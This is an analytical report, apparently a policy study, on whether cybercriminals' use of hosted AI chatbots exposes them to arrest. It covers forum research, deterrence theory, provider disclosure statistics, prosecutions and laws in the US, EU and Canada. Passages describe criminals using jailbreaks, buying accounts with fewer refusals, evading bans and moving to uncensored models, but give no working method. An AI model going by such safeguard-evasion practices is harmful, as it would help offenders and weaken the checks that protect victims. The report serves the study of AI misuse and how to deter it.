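Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, studied posts that Flare Systems, a security company, had copied from cybercrime forums. They searched for discussions of AI and its malicious uses from January to July 2025 and found 12,707 threads. After reading a summary of each, they kept 163, containing 2,264 messages by 1,661 people on 21 forums. They excluded threads on topics such as sexual images and trading bots that supposedly always make money. Some of the forums vet new members, and the researchers rated the technical level of almost a third of the threads as high.

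They then labelled the discussions by theme. Attempts to use legal AI products for crime made up 24.4% of the labels, and all worries combined made up 17.6%. Members' fear for their own security made up 3.2%. They more often doubted that AI worked (8.8%) or complained that chatbots were filling the forums with worthless posts (4.8%). The 24.4% corresponds to 61 threads, which implies about 250 labels in total, so the 3.2% is about eight labels.

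Members who did raise the subject agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with law enforcement. One told the others to imagine, each time they opened a new chat, that they had been "summoned to the police station". Another warned that logging in to an OpenAI account can identify someone even if they connect through Tor. Members were just as wary of AI services sold by criminals, fearing that the police might run them as traps or that the sellers might take whatever their customers had stolen.

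They were right that the companies can pass on what they know, since OpenAI's policy allows it to report users on its own initiative. But a small-time fraudster could believe this and still not expect a visit from the police, because he may assume that OpenAI reports ransomware gangs but would not report someone like him.

It is hard to tell why there are so few such posts. Members may rarely mention the police because they feel safe, or because they all take the danger for granted. Other fears get more attention. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found hackers worrying that AI could take work from them.

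### Ordinary offenders and exceptional attackers

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a much larger collection, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts. Their main sample holds 97,895 threads started between November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025. They chose threads by search words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "model", so the sample includes much that has nothing to do with AI. Their software found 122 topics in the sample, and they counted 11 of these as AI-related. They analysed 3,203 threads closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later extended the sample to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read another 575.

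The researchers found that AI had done little to help novices. People who could already program saved time, mostly on ordinary coding, but beginners could not find or fix a model's mistakes and did better with ready-made scripts. They saw no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new security flaw. Many members began using Claude from January 2026, but beginners kept complaining that they could not get anything useful out of it.

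Safeguards seemed to work better than their reputation suggests. By late 2024, forum members struggled to find jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, and those they found usually worked for a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make misuse difficult enough to hinder crime on a large scale, even though determined people get round them. They also say police could watch what people do on chatbots, a possibility forum members had noticed too.

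AI companies and security researchers report more alarming cases. Anthropic described a lone French-speaking activist who broke into at least 14 organisations, and OALABS studied the files of an amateur who broke into 14 companies. Dupont's data stops in July 2025, and the next month Cawley (2025), in *Anthropic Stops Hacker From Using Claude AI to Breach Companies*, reported an earlier case of the same kind. Hughes and colleagues distrust such reports because companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. That is a fair objection to a provider's account, but the OALABS evidence came from the attacker's own files.

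The two kinds of source can both be right because they cover different people. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 offenders who try AI carry out a serious attack with it. If the 3,203 threads came from 3,203 such offenders chosen at random, there would be a 53% chance that none of them had carried out such an attack. An AI company searches its accounts specifically for those attackers. Most of the forum posts are also older than the attacks in Anthropic's latest report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026.

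Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI brought real gains, someone on the forums would be selling tools or guides based on it. This argument is weaker for AI agents because a criminal can get an agent straight from its maker. When forum members asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents. A market has also since begun to appear. In *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that criminals now sell an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen keys, and that talk of AI agents has risen by 67%.

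### What forum posts cannot show

The Cambridge archive covers only forums that anyone can join, so it misses closed groups and the larger gangs. Dupont's sample is broader, but it cannot include private conversations. Sophos' *AI in the underground* adds that some criminals may prefer to test AI quietly. The people who fear the police most may be the least likely to post, in which case the forums make offenders seem less afraid of getting caught than they are.

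Some forum members are police or security analysts who join under false identities and have to post regularly to seem genuine. Dupont and colleagues cannot tell how many of their 2,264 messages came from such people. If only about eight labels concern security, two planted discussions would account for a quarter of the evidence. The researchers also suggest that the police could plant stories about criminals exposed by AI tools, and offer fake tools to destroy trust in real ones. If they did, later forum studies would partly measure the police campaign.

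What people write also differs from what they do. The suspect in the OALABS case may have read many warnings about chatbots before he asked Claude to edit his CV. Similarly, in Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont suggests tracking how many criminal products claim to use AI, but he cautions that advertising does not prove that anyone has adopted them.

Neither study was designed to measure perceived risk. Both teams searched for talk about AI, not arrest, and neither could ask members how likely they thought the police were to catch them. Researchers studying offline crime have asked offenders that question repeatedly over several years.

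### How offenders revise their estimates

The most useful data comes from Pathways to Desistance, which interviewed 1,354 serious young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years after their convictions. In *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, Anwar and Loughran (2011) used this data to test whether offenders learn about risk as Bayesians, who change their beliefs when they get new evidence, but change them less if those beliefs already rest on a lot of evidence.

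In a simple version, an offender starts as though he had seen n offences, k of which led to an arrest. He then commits m offences himself, and the police arrest him for a of them. His new estimate of the risk is

(k + a) / (n + m)

The table shows this for two hypothetical offenders who both start with an estimate of 10%. The newcomer's estimate is based on 20 offences and the veteran's on 200.

| Offender | Estimate at the start | After one offence and an arrest | After ten offences and no arrest |
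|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 10% | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| Veteran | 10% | 10.4% | 9.5% |

Anwar and Loughran found that offenders who committed one crime and were arrested for it raised their estimate of the risk of being caught by 6.3% compared with those who were not arrested. Experienced offenders reacted less. An arrest for a violent crime also raised the estimated risk of crimes committed for money, though perhaps by slightly less. An arrest for online fraud might therefore make hacking seem riskier too.

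*Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015), a bulletin for the US Justice Department, put the average effect of an arrest on perceived risk at about 5%. The effect also wears off, according to *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026), which combines the Pathways interviews with a survey of young people in Denver. People arrested recently rated the risk clearly higher, while those arrested longer ago showed a small change that could have been due to chance.

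In the Pathways data, offending fell steadily as perceived risk rose from 30% to 90%, but below about 30%, changes in it made no difference. If hackers are similar, one whose perceived risk rises from 1% to 10% will offend as much as before. Attacks fell after police action against booters, though, which such a threshold doesn't easily explain unless the customers greatly overestimated their risk or had lost their supplier.

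Offenders' uncertainty about the risk of being caught may matter more than their estimate of it. For crimes committed for money, a low perceived risk deterred offenders more when they were unsure how high it was. Forum members who believe that AI companies work with the police, but don't know when or how often, are similarly unsure. If the actual risk is low, their vague suspicion might deter them more than an accurate figure would.

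### A ban without a visit from the police

When an AI company closes a fraudster's account, he learns that the company noticed him, which should raise his estimate of the risk of being caught. If the police have not come after several months, his estimate should fall again.

A banned user who hears nothing from the police will stay worried for longer if he thinks they work slowly. Suppose that after the ban he sees a 10% chance that they are investigating him. If he expects them to turn up within a year in 60% of such investigations, a year without contact cuts his estimate to about 4%. If he expects them that soon in only 20% of investigations, his estimate is still about 8%.

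An offender who is banned repeatedly without hearing from the police can learn to ignore bans. Suppose he starts out believing that half of all banned users hear from the police, as though he had seen four bans lead to two visits. After he has been banned five times without a visit, the formula puts his estimate at two in nine, or 22%. With each new ban, he loses an account and an afternoon's work. In the decision rule of Nagin and colleagues, this raises his costs but barely changes his estimate of the chance of being caught.

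Beginners may react more strongly both to being caught and to getting away with it. *Proactive Criminal Thinking and Restrictive Deterrence*, a study of drug dealers, cites earlier research in which less experienced offenders gave more weight to their latest experience with arrest. A first ban might therefore frighten a teenager badly, but a few months without trouble might reassure him just as quickly.

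Offenders also learn from each other's cases. Sophos describes how a forum administrator's post about the hacker who used Claude against Mexican government networks led members to discuss AI in attacks and exchange stolen Claude code. Nobody has publicly named a suspect, so readers could conclude that even a conspicuous attacker on a monitored service can avoid arrest, although the ShinyHunters arrests are a reason to conclude the opposite.

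Nobody appears to have tested this on banned AI users. A ban falls somewhere between an arrest and an undetected crime, and the Pathways researchers studied teenagers who committed robberies, assaults and drug offences. Their results make it plausible that a ban with no further consequences weakens deterrence over time, but they don't show by how much.

### Caution and bought accounts

Some forum members respond to the risk by watching what they type, and they advise each other to keep names and other identifying details out of their prompts. This is restrictive deterrence, meaning they keep offending but expose themselves less. Leaving out these details can make a chat less useful as evidence of intent.

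How careful someone is may depend on how he sees himself. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*, a research review, describes perceived risk as the average risk adjusted to the individual. In its example, an office worker sells a little cannabis in a city that punishes 5% of drug offenders a year, but has reasons to think the 5% does not apply to him. A forum member who asks a chatbot only for ordinary code may reason the same way, because he needs no jailbreak and his requests look like any other programmer's.

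Others buy accounts. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in resold chatbot accounts and requests for help getting round bans, similar to what the forums once had for social media accounts. Sophos found sellers offering access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, by the security company ReliaQuest, describes a seller of accounts meant for vetted security staff, on which the chatbot refuses fewer requests. The price rose from $140 to $600. ReliaQuest could not verify that the accounts were real, and Hughes and colleagues noticed more fake offers of Claude access in 2026.

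The trade in AI accounts is poor evidence that offenders fear arrest. Buyers mostly want to save money, avoid usage limits, get fewer refusals and reduce the chance of a ban. An account in someone else's name may also make them harder to trace, as stolen keys do, but few buyers give that as a reason.

### Moving to open-weight models

Dupont and colleagues found that members valued open-weight models mainly because they have fewer restrictions, and also because nobody can monitor a model that runs at home. ReliaQuest sees members moving from jailbroken chatbots to uncensored open-weight models, which they find more predictable and which no company can cut off. Some instead pay for an uncensored model that someone else runs. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes one sold by subscription. Customers don't need their own hardware, but they have to trust a criminal with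 their prompts.

The usual complaint about models run at home is that they are weak. In June 2025 one member begged the others to stop recommending them, saying they would never deliver "even 1% of the speed, power and depth" of commercial ones. When a member wanted to train a malware-writing model on a single gaming graphics card, others said it would take months or years. Hughes and colleagues also report that members found offline models slower and far less capable. The one advantage of offline models was that a jailbreak, once found, kept working, because nobody updates the model.

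By the end of 2026, the complaint about quality was largely out of date. The best open-weight models were only months behind the best hosted models, which had improved a great deal since the forum posts of mid-2025.

The complaint about hardware still holds. DeepSeek's R1, a model that forum members discussed in 2025, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Even at half a byte each, they fill about 336 gigabytes of memory, the capacity of 14 high-end gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. Smaller models fit on one card but perform worse. An offender could rent a server instead, but then a company would again have records of him.

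Whether the move is worth it depends on the task. A fraudster who needs convincing emails can use a small model, while someone who wants an agent to break into networks on its own gains much more from the strongest models. ReliaQuest observes that many criminals only want a model that is good enough, cheap and unlikely to refuse. If so, fraudsters will disappear from provider logs sooner than ambitious intruders, though intruders can also use stolen accounts.

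At present, fear of arrest alone would seldom justify switching from a hosted model to one run at home. With the invented sanction of $200,000 and 50% chance of punishment after an arrest, an offender who thinks a provider's log adds 0.5 percentage points to his risk of arrest per attack would expect the log to cost him $500 per attack on average. If running a model at home adds $2,000 of work per attack, he stays with the hosted one. Once better open-weight models bring the extra work below $500, he has a reason to switch, even if hosted chatbots never refuse his requests.

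Refusals can drive a criminal away from hosted chatbots much sooner, so the two benefits that Hughes and colleagues see in these chatbots partly work against each other. ReliaQuest argues that safeguards help even if they only push criminals onto weaker models, but a criminal who leaves a hosted model also leaves the place where police could watch him. Suppose 100 fraudsters steal equal amounts, refusals drive 30 of them to models they run at home, and the weaker models cut those 30 fraudsters' takings by a fifth. Total losses would fall by 6%, but the chatbot companies would have new records on only 70 of the fraudsters.

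## How often AI company records lead to an arrest

The fraudsters who stay on hosted chatbots run a higher risk of arrest only if someone uses the AI company's records to find them. The records raise the certainty of detection when they point the police to a new suspect. If the police had already found the suspect, the records mainly raise the chance of conviction after arrest, and Nagin found little evidence that this deters crime.

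No company or police force seems to publish how many arrests began with AI company records. The available evidence consists of the companies' counts of government requests, a few criminal cases, and the companies' own accounts of the misuse they stopped.

### Government requests for user data

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the number of government requests for user data they receive every six months. Non-content requests are typically subpoenas, and content requests search warrants. Emergency requests concern a danger of death or serious injury, so hacking seldom qualifies. The table includes the latest figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, and dashes mark missing figures.

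| Half-year | OpenAI, non-content | OpenAI, content | OpenAI, emergency | Anthropic, non-content | Anthropic, content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 | – | – |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| January–June 2025 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | – | – |

Governments sent OpenAI 71 requests for records in the second half of 2024 and 794 in the first half of 2026. Growth in ChatGPT's users explains part of the rise. But 794 is still a small number for all the world's governments and all types of crime. Police in England and Wales alone record about 640,000 fraud and computer misuse offences in six months. If every request had concerned one of those, there would have been about one request for every 800 offences.

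In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65% of non-content requests, 83% of content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. Those disclosures covered up to 392 accounts, three times as many as a year earlier. In the first half of 2024, OpenAI disclosed data on no more than 60 accounts.

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic gave data in response to both content requests and seven of the 20 non-content requests. It also received seven preservation requests, in which the police ask a company to keep an account's data while they obtain a court order or warrant. These requests can matter more than their small number suggests, because a provider may otherwise delete API records within 30 days. Anthropic counted no requests in the first half of 2025 and one in the half-year before, for which it gave no data.

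Neither company breaks its figures down by type of crime. If between a tenth and half of OpenAI's 146 content requests concerned cybercrime, that would be about 15 to 73 requests in six months. The counts also leave out American national security demands, which companies may publish only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249, and some of those demands may have concerned foreign hackers.

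Figures from a larger company are also hard to interpret. Microsoft received 190 requests about its enterprise customers in the second half of 2025 and had to hand over content in 45 cases and non-content data in 49. In the rest, Microsoft rejected the request, had no data, or told the police to ask the customer, or the police withdrew the request. The total covers all of Microsoft's business products, so it does not show how often the police wanted records of AI use.

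### Asking who typed a prompt

OpenAI's rules for government requests require the police to identify the account unambiguously. In guidance for civil lawsuits, OpenAI (2026) warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name, a network address or a phone number alone. Detectives who have only a network address from a victim's server may therefore be unable to get the attacker's records, even if the attacker used ChatGPT.

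When the police don't know who a suspect is, they can give an AI company a prompt and ask who typed it. Abdalla (2026) describes this "reverse search" in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* and gives an American child-safety case as an example. According to Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, federal agents had spent a year failing to identify the administrator of a child exploitation site on the dark web. The administrator then told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT, and the agents obtained a warrant. Abdalla reports that the request helped solve the case.

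A reverse search would be harder to use against a hacker, because the police seldom know what he typed. But he may leave a script or a ransom note on the victim's machine. If a chatbot wrote it, the provider could in principle search its stored answers for the same text. The police would have to work out which provider to ask and make the request before the company deleted the answers.

### Hacking cases that reached the police

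In the best-documented prosecution, the police found the suspect before they used his ChatGPT conversations. Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) describes a man accused of downloading almost 9,000 sensitive documents from a New South Wales courts website. Police charged him in April 2025, when they searched a home in Sydney and seized two laptops. Prosecutors now allege that ChatGPT wrote his download scripts and want to use the conversations as evidence. He has pleaded not guilty.

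The chats matter in that case because they may help show whether the man knew he lacked permission, which his lawyer suggested prosecutors must prove. The lawyer told the court that there may be no dispute about who was responsible for some of the conduct. The prosecution alleges that the man asked ChatGPT for "coaching" on what to tell the police. His lawyer says he asked whether what was done was unauthorised, which could mean that he suspected it was or that he did not know.

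Japanese police have arrested several teenagers who used chatbots. dev.ua's *ChatGPT helped a teenager from Osaka carry out a cyberattack* describes a 17-year-old accused of breaking into the app of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafés, in January 2025 and reaching nearly 7.25 million customer records. When his program failed, he asked ChatGPT to explain the errors and suggest ways past the site's protection. He admitted the attack. Investigators could have learned about the chats from his devices, his account or his confession, and it isn't clear how they traced him.

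Tokyo police also do not appear to have credited an AI company with finding the three boys accused of breaking into the system of Rakuten Mobile, a phone company.

In July 2026, police arrested a 26-year-old fugitive in Phuket, Thailand. OECD's *Thai Fugitive Uses AI Chatbots to Learn Hacking, Commits Cybercrimes*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the arrest to his "AI-enabled cybercrimes", not to AI company records. The police had ample reason to look for him without a tip from a chatbot company. They already had warrants for him, which he had allegedly tried to erase by breaking into their databases, and he then hacked a gaming website, causing a loss of more than 200,000 baht.

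South Korea's first arrests for large-scale hacking with AI followed in October. According to *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (Yonhap, 2026), seven suspects stole 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations and demanded a total of 360 million won ($272,000) from 38 of them. In *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026) adds that the alleged leader began using an AI programming agent and an autonomous hacking tool called Artex at the end of August. He used them to break into 60 companies in 44 days, while the group had taken about a year to break into the first 30 or so.

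Police, who had him in custody, handed his case to prosecutors on 23 October, ten days after the last of those 60 intrusions. The burst of attacks may have exposed him, or detectives may already have been close. Neither explanation attributes the arrest to AI records. Victims' reports cannot have shown the police the full extent of the attacks, because only 15 organisations had reported a loss when the police announced the case.

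AI records produced a doubtful lead in another Korean case. In early October 2026, an attacker using Artex broke into at least five lenders and exposed the details of about 25,000 customers of one bank. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike found a session in which the attacker asked an AI agent to draft a CV for a security researcher. The CV gave an age of 26, a university in southern China and a city. But the attacker had first entered a birth date that would make him 19, and nobody has verified any of these details. He may have been writing about someone else or leaving a false trail.

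The police had few other leads. They had found 28 network addresses, but the attacker had used most of them to hide his real one. They had announced no arrest by 8 October. The agent software was Anthropic's Claude Code, but it was running models from Zhipu AI and xAI, so Anthropic may have held no copy of the requests. The lead came from a security firm's research, not a provider's referral, as it did with the man in Addis Ababa whose CV OALABS found.

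None of the known prosecutions for hacking clearly began with an AI company's records, though a few may have, since police rarely explain how they found someone. The records' value as evidence once police have a suspect is clearer, and could be considerable. If chats had provided enough evidence for a charge in one in twenty of the 916 computer misuse cases that police in England and Wales closed because of evidential difficulties, charges would have risen from 61 to about 107. Chats would not help in the many cases where the victim does not want a prosecution.

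### From a threat report to a defendant

The misuse cases that AI companies report start from AI records but mostly end with closed accounts. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covers a February OpenAI report about romance scammers, people posing as law firms and American officials, and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI banned them. No named defendant appears to have resulted from that report, OpenAI's report on the Cambodian scam network or Anthropic's account of the Hunan students.

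This is weaker evidence than it looks, because investigations take years and a company that helps the police may not be allowed to say so. Many of the offenders are also in countries that would not arrest them.

Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but governments asked it about at most 63 accounts in the previous half-year, not counting requests to preserve data. Most bans probably have nothing to do with serious crime, since Anthropic also closes accounts for breaches of its commercial terms and for use from countries it does not serve. Some bans are mistakes, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 after 398,000 appeals.

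AI companies can report many offences when the offence is easy to recognise. In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation, and Anthropic sent 15,079. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploaded files against known images. Investigators have no comparable list of criminal prompts, because a security tester and a thief may ask for the same script.

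Threats of violence are a closer comparison, since staff have to judge what the user means. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that OpenAI told the authorities about possible violence more than 200 times between July and September. OpenAI did not publish the number of arrests that followed or an earlier figure for comparison.

Some of these referrals have led to prosecutions. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's staff reviewed the conversation and reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators, who arrested him. He paid $100,000 in bail, reportedly lost his job at an investment bank, and later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His case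 fits Nagin's point that an arrest does a suspect serious harm before any sentence.

In Brazil, police held a farmer for 54 days over an alleged plan to kill his son, after OpenAI alerted the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian government. His lawyer denies the charge and, according to Rijo, objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. In December 2026, Israeli prosecutors indicted a man after Claude flagged his alleged threats to kill his wife (Waqas, 2026, *Man Indicted in Israel After Claude Flags Alleged Threats to Kill*). Police say he had asked Claude to delete the whole conversation.

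So a provider's records can lead to a court case. But in these cases the police had compelling reasons to move quickly, and they could reach each suspect. Neither is true when an intruder works from another country through a stolen account. Most hacking would also fall short of OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to the police, which is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

### Multiplying the steps

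The chance that a provider's records lead to an arrest is the product of the chances of several steps, like the chance that an offence ends in a conviction. Nobody has measured the chance of each step, so the figures below are invented. The last two columns show how much each step could raise the overall chance if the others stayed the same.

| Step | Chance, given the step before | Share of AI-assisted offences left | Final result if this step never failed | Chance at this step that would give a final result of 0.5% |
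|---|---|---|---|---|
| The offender uses a hosted model | 60% | 60% | 0.54% | 93% |
| The provider flags the misuse | 30% | 18% | 1.08% | 47% |
| Someone establishes his identity | 30% | 5.4% | 1.08% | 47% |
| The provider refers the case | 30% | 1.6% | 1.08% | 47% |
| The police act | 20% | 0.32% | 1.62% | 31% |

With these figures, AI records lead the police to about three in every 1,000 AI-assisted offences. That can be set against what offenders gain from AI. Suppose it cuts the ordinary risk of being caught from 1% per offence to 0.5%, whether by hiding attackers or by swamping investigators with cases. If x is the risk that the provider's records add, and the two risks are independent, the offender's total risk is

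1 − (1 − 0.005) × (1 − x)

The total chance of being caught for each offence equals the original 1% when x is just over 0.5%. When x is 0.32%, the total is about 0.82%, so the records offset nearly two-thirds of the loss. Over 50 offences, the chance of being caught at least once would then be 34%, compared with 39% before AI and 22% if no provider kept any records.

The police step limits the result most because it has the lowest chance. If the police acted on every referral, the result would be five times as high. Even an increase from 20% to 31% would offset the fall in ordinary risk. The hosted-model step has the least room to rise, but it could easily fall. If better open-weight models cut it from 60% to 30%, the final result would halve to 0.16%.

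The risk varies widely around these averages, because an offender who is easy to catch at one step tends to be easy to catch at the others. Suppose half of all offenders are careless. They use a hosted model 90% of the time, the provider flags 50% of them, and someone identifies 55% of those. For the careful half, the figures are 30%, 10% and 5%. The provider refers 30% of cases in both groups, and the police act on 30% of referrals for the careless and 10% for the careful. The average chance at each step is the same as in the table, but the average risk is now 1.1%, more than three times as high. The risk is 2.2% for a careless offender and about one in 22,000 for a careful one.

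If each offence gives the company a separate chance to catch the offender, the 0.32% chance grows to about 15% over 50 offences. If he commits all 50 from one account that the company judges only once, the chance stays at 0.32%. Real cases probably lie in between.

Anthropic's figures give a reason to think the invented chances are too generous. If one in 1,000 of the accounts it banned in the first half of 2026 had been used for hacking or online fraud, 11,400 accounts would already have passed the first two steps. The remaining three steps would turn them into about 205 police actions in six months, from one company. Yet in the previous half-year, Anthropic received only 29 requests in total, for all crimes, including the seven to preserve data. Police who pursued a referral would normally need to ask for more of the account's data, so 205 cases should produce more requests than that. Requests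 to Anthropic may have risen since, as they did at OpenAI, but probably not by enough to match 205 cases.

The 30% referral rate may be the least reliable figure. If providers referred only 1% of the hackers they identified, their records would lead to an arrest in about 0.01% of offences, or one in 9,300. That would do almost nothing to offset a fall in the risk of being caught from 1% to 0.5%.

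But the ordinary risk may be far lower than 1%. Police in England and Wales bring charges in about 0.11% of recorded computer misuse offences. If AI halved that rate, AI company records would have to add only 0.055 percentage points to make up the loss. A referral rate of 5% would be just about enough if every police action led to a charge, and 10% would be enough if half did.

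## Proposals for AI companies to help the police

AI companies probably report to the police far fewer than 5% or 10% of the hackers they catch. American law limits what they may voluntarily disclose, and their own policies focus on threats to life. Governments and others have proposed ways to get more help from them, but most of the proposals concern violence.

### What the law allows now

The main American statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally bars companies from giving customers' communications to the government. *Closing the Reporting Gap*, Van Dort's article for a University of Minnesota law journal, explains that a company may nonetheless disclose a conversation if it believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires it to do so without delay. No American law obliges it to report such a threat.

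Other exceptions could matter more for hacking. A company may disclose data to protect its rights and property, which could cover data about someone who pays for its service with stolen cards. It may also disclose data with the customer's consent, so if a thief uses a bank's API key, the bank can probably consent to the log's release. A company may also tell the police about evidence of a crime that it found inadvertently, though a company that scans chats for misuse finds such evidence on purpose. Congress wrote the Act for email and data storage, and it is unclear whether it covers chatbots. If it doesn't, what a company may volunteer depends largely on its own policy.

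Police need legal process to request data. Since 18 August 2026, an EU regulation on electronic evidence has let authorities in one member state send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. The representative must answer within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency.

| What the police want | United States | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, connection addresses | Subpoena | Order from a prosecutor or judge, for any crime |
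| Detailed records of activity | Court order based on specific facts | Order from a judge, for serious or listed crimes |
| Prompts and answers | Warrant | Order from a judge, for serious or listed crimes |
| A halt to deletion | Police request, for 90 days and then 90 more | Preservation order, for 60 days and then 30 more |

The EU regulation defines a serious crime as one with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and its listed crimes include hacking and online payment fraud, so it clearly covers cybercrime. It probably also covers chatbots that store their users' conversations, although it does not mention chatbots by name.

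The regulation may most affect European police who want ChatGPT records. An Irish company provides ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Under the rules OpenAI adopted in January 2026, police outside Ireland have to go through diplomatic channels or mutual legal assistance, the formal process by which one state gathers evidence for another. Under the regulation, a German judge should now be able to order the records directly.

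OpenAI also tells users before it hands over their data, unless the law forbids it or the case is exceptional. Police who don't want to alert a suspect may therefore need a secrecy order as well.

Anthropic likewise answers government requests only if they come with valid legal process, except when answering could prevent imminent physical harm or death. However, its revised policy lets it share a consumer's details and conversations without a subpoena, on a "good faith belief", according to *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026). The change does not apply to corporate customers or API users. Both companies' policies now allow them to report a hacker, but neither company has promised to do so.

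### Why hacking seldom counts as an emergency

A thief who copies a customer database or empties bank accounts can do great harm without endangering anyone's life. An attack on a hospital or a water plant might qualify as an emergency, but the company would have to recognise it in time, since there may be no emergency left to prevent once the attacker has left with the data. An attacker can also give an AI agent a hospital's network address without saying whose it is.

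If one hacking case in 50 endangered life and the company recognised half of those in time, it could use the emergency exception in 1% of cases. That is well short of the 5% to 10% that might offset AI's effect on the risk of being caught.

OpenAI also filters out most cases before they reach the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes software that flags conversations and trained staff who review them in context. Investigators then examine a small subset in depth, and the company refers to the police only those that meet its threshold of imminent and credible harm. Most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only OpenAI and the user. If many people who discuss violence lose only their accounts, a hacker has little reason to expect a harsher response.

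### The Tumbler Ridge case

In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, according to Van Dort, and some debated whether to tell the Canadian police. Owen and Hayes (2026) write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold for doing so. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but did not contact the police until after the attack.

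In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that staff had seen no "credible and imminent planning" in the account (O'Leary, 2026). In the months before the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it found it today.

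The killer had also opened a second ChatGPT account, although OpenAI runs a system meant to stop banned users from returning. The company found the account only after the killer's name became public. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users and a direct contact for the Canadian police. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for the failure to report.

In this case, the company flagged the user and its staff reviewed the account but did not refer it to the police, so referral is an obvious target for reform. However, OpenAI loosened its referral criteria only for violence, and a hacker who opened a second account would benefit from the same weakness in detecting returning users.

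### What Canada has done since

Two Canadian bills concern what AI companies tell the police, and neither is yet law. The government introduced the first, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), in June 2026, partly in response to Tumbler Ridge. It would require chatbot operators to tell a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria they use, "if any", to decide when to notify the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. They would also have to report how often they had notified the police. The bill would not require them to make these notifications.

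It also does not cover hacking or fraud. The seven kinds of harmful content it lists include child abuse material, hatred and incitement to violence. It covers only chatbots that can simulate a lasting human relationship. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) reports a law professor's complaint that the Commission would have to decide which products are companions and which are productivity tools. A programming agent looks much more like a productivity tool than a companion.

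However, an opinion article in the Epoch Times predicts that the bill's fines of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor more chats and disclose more of them to the police. If so, the extra reports would mostly concern violence, because that is what the Commission would ask about.

By 5 December 2026, a parliamentary committee had one day of hearings left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). British Columbia had wanted a stronger bill from the start, The Canadian Press reported in June in *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September, the province's attorney general asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to hold AI accountable. That month, after media reports that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge killer, Prime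 Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. It was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law, according to Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

The other bill, C-22, would cover cybercrime because it would give the police general powers to obtain data. The Senate passed it on 3 December by 58 votes to 6 and sent it back to the House of Commons with amendments (Geist, 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*). It would let courts order anyone who serves the public to identify a subscriber if the police have reasonable grounds for suspicion. It would not require companies to report anyone. Ministers treated that as a separate question, on which they might propose another law.

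### Wider voluntary referral

AI companies could refer serious hackers to the police, as well as people who threaten violence. OpenAI has already offered to work with governments and other companies on best practice for referrals about violence. The threshold for referring a cybercrime case might be clear evidence of a break-in or attempted extortion. The man in Addis Ababa who asked Claude to set a ransom for stolen data would have met that threshold.

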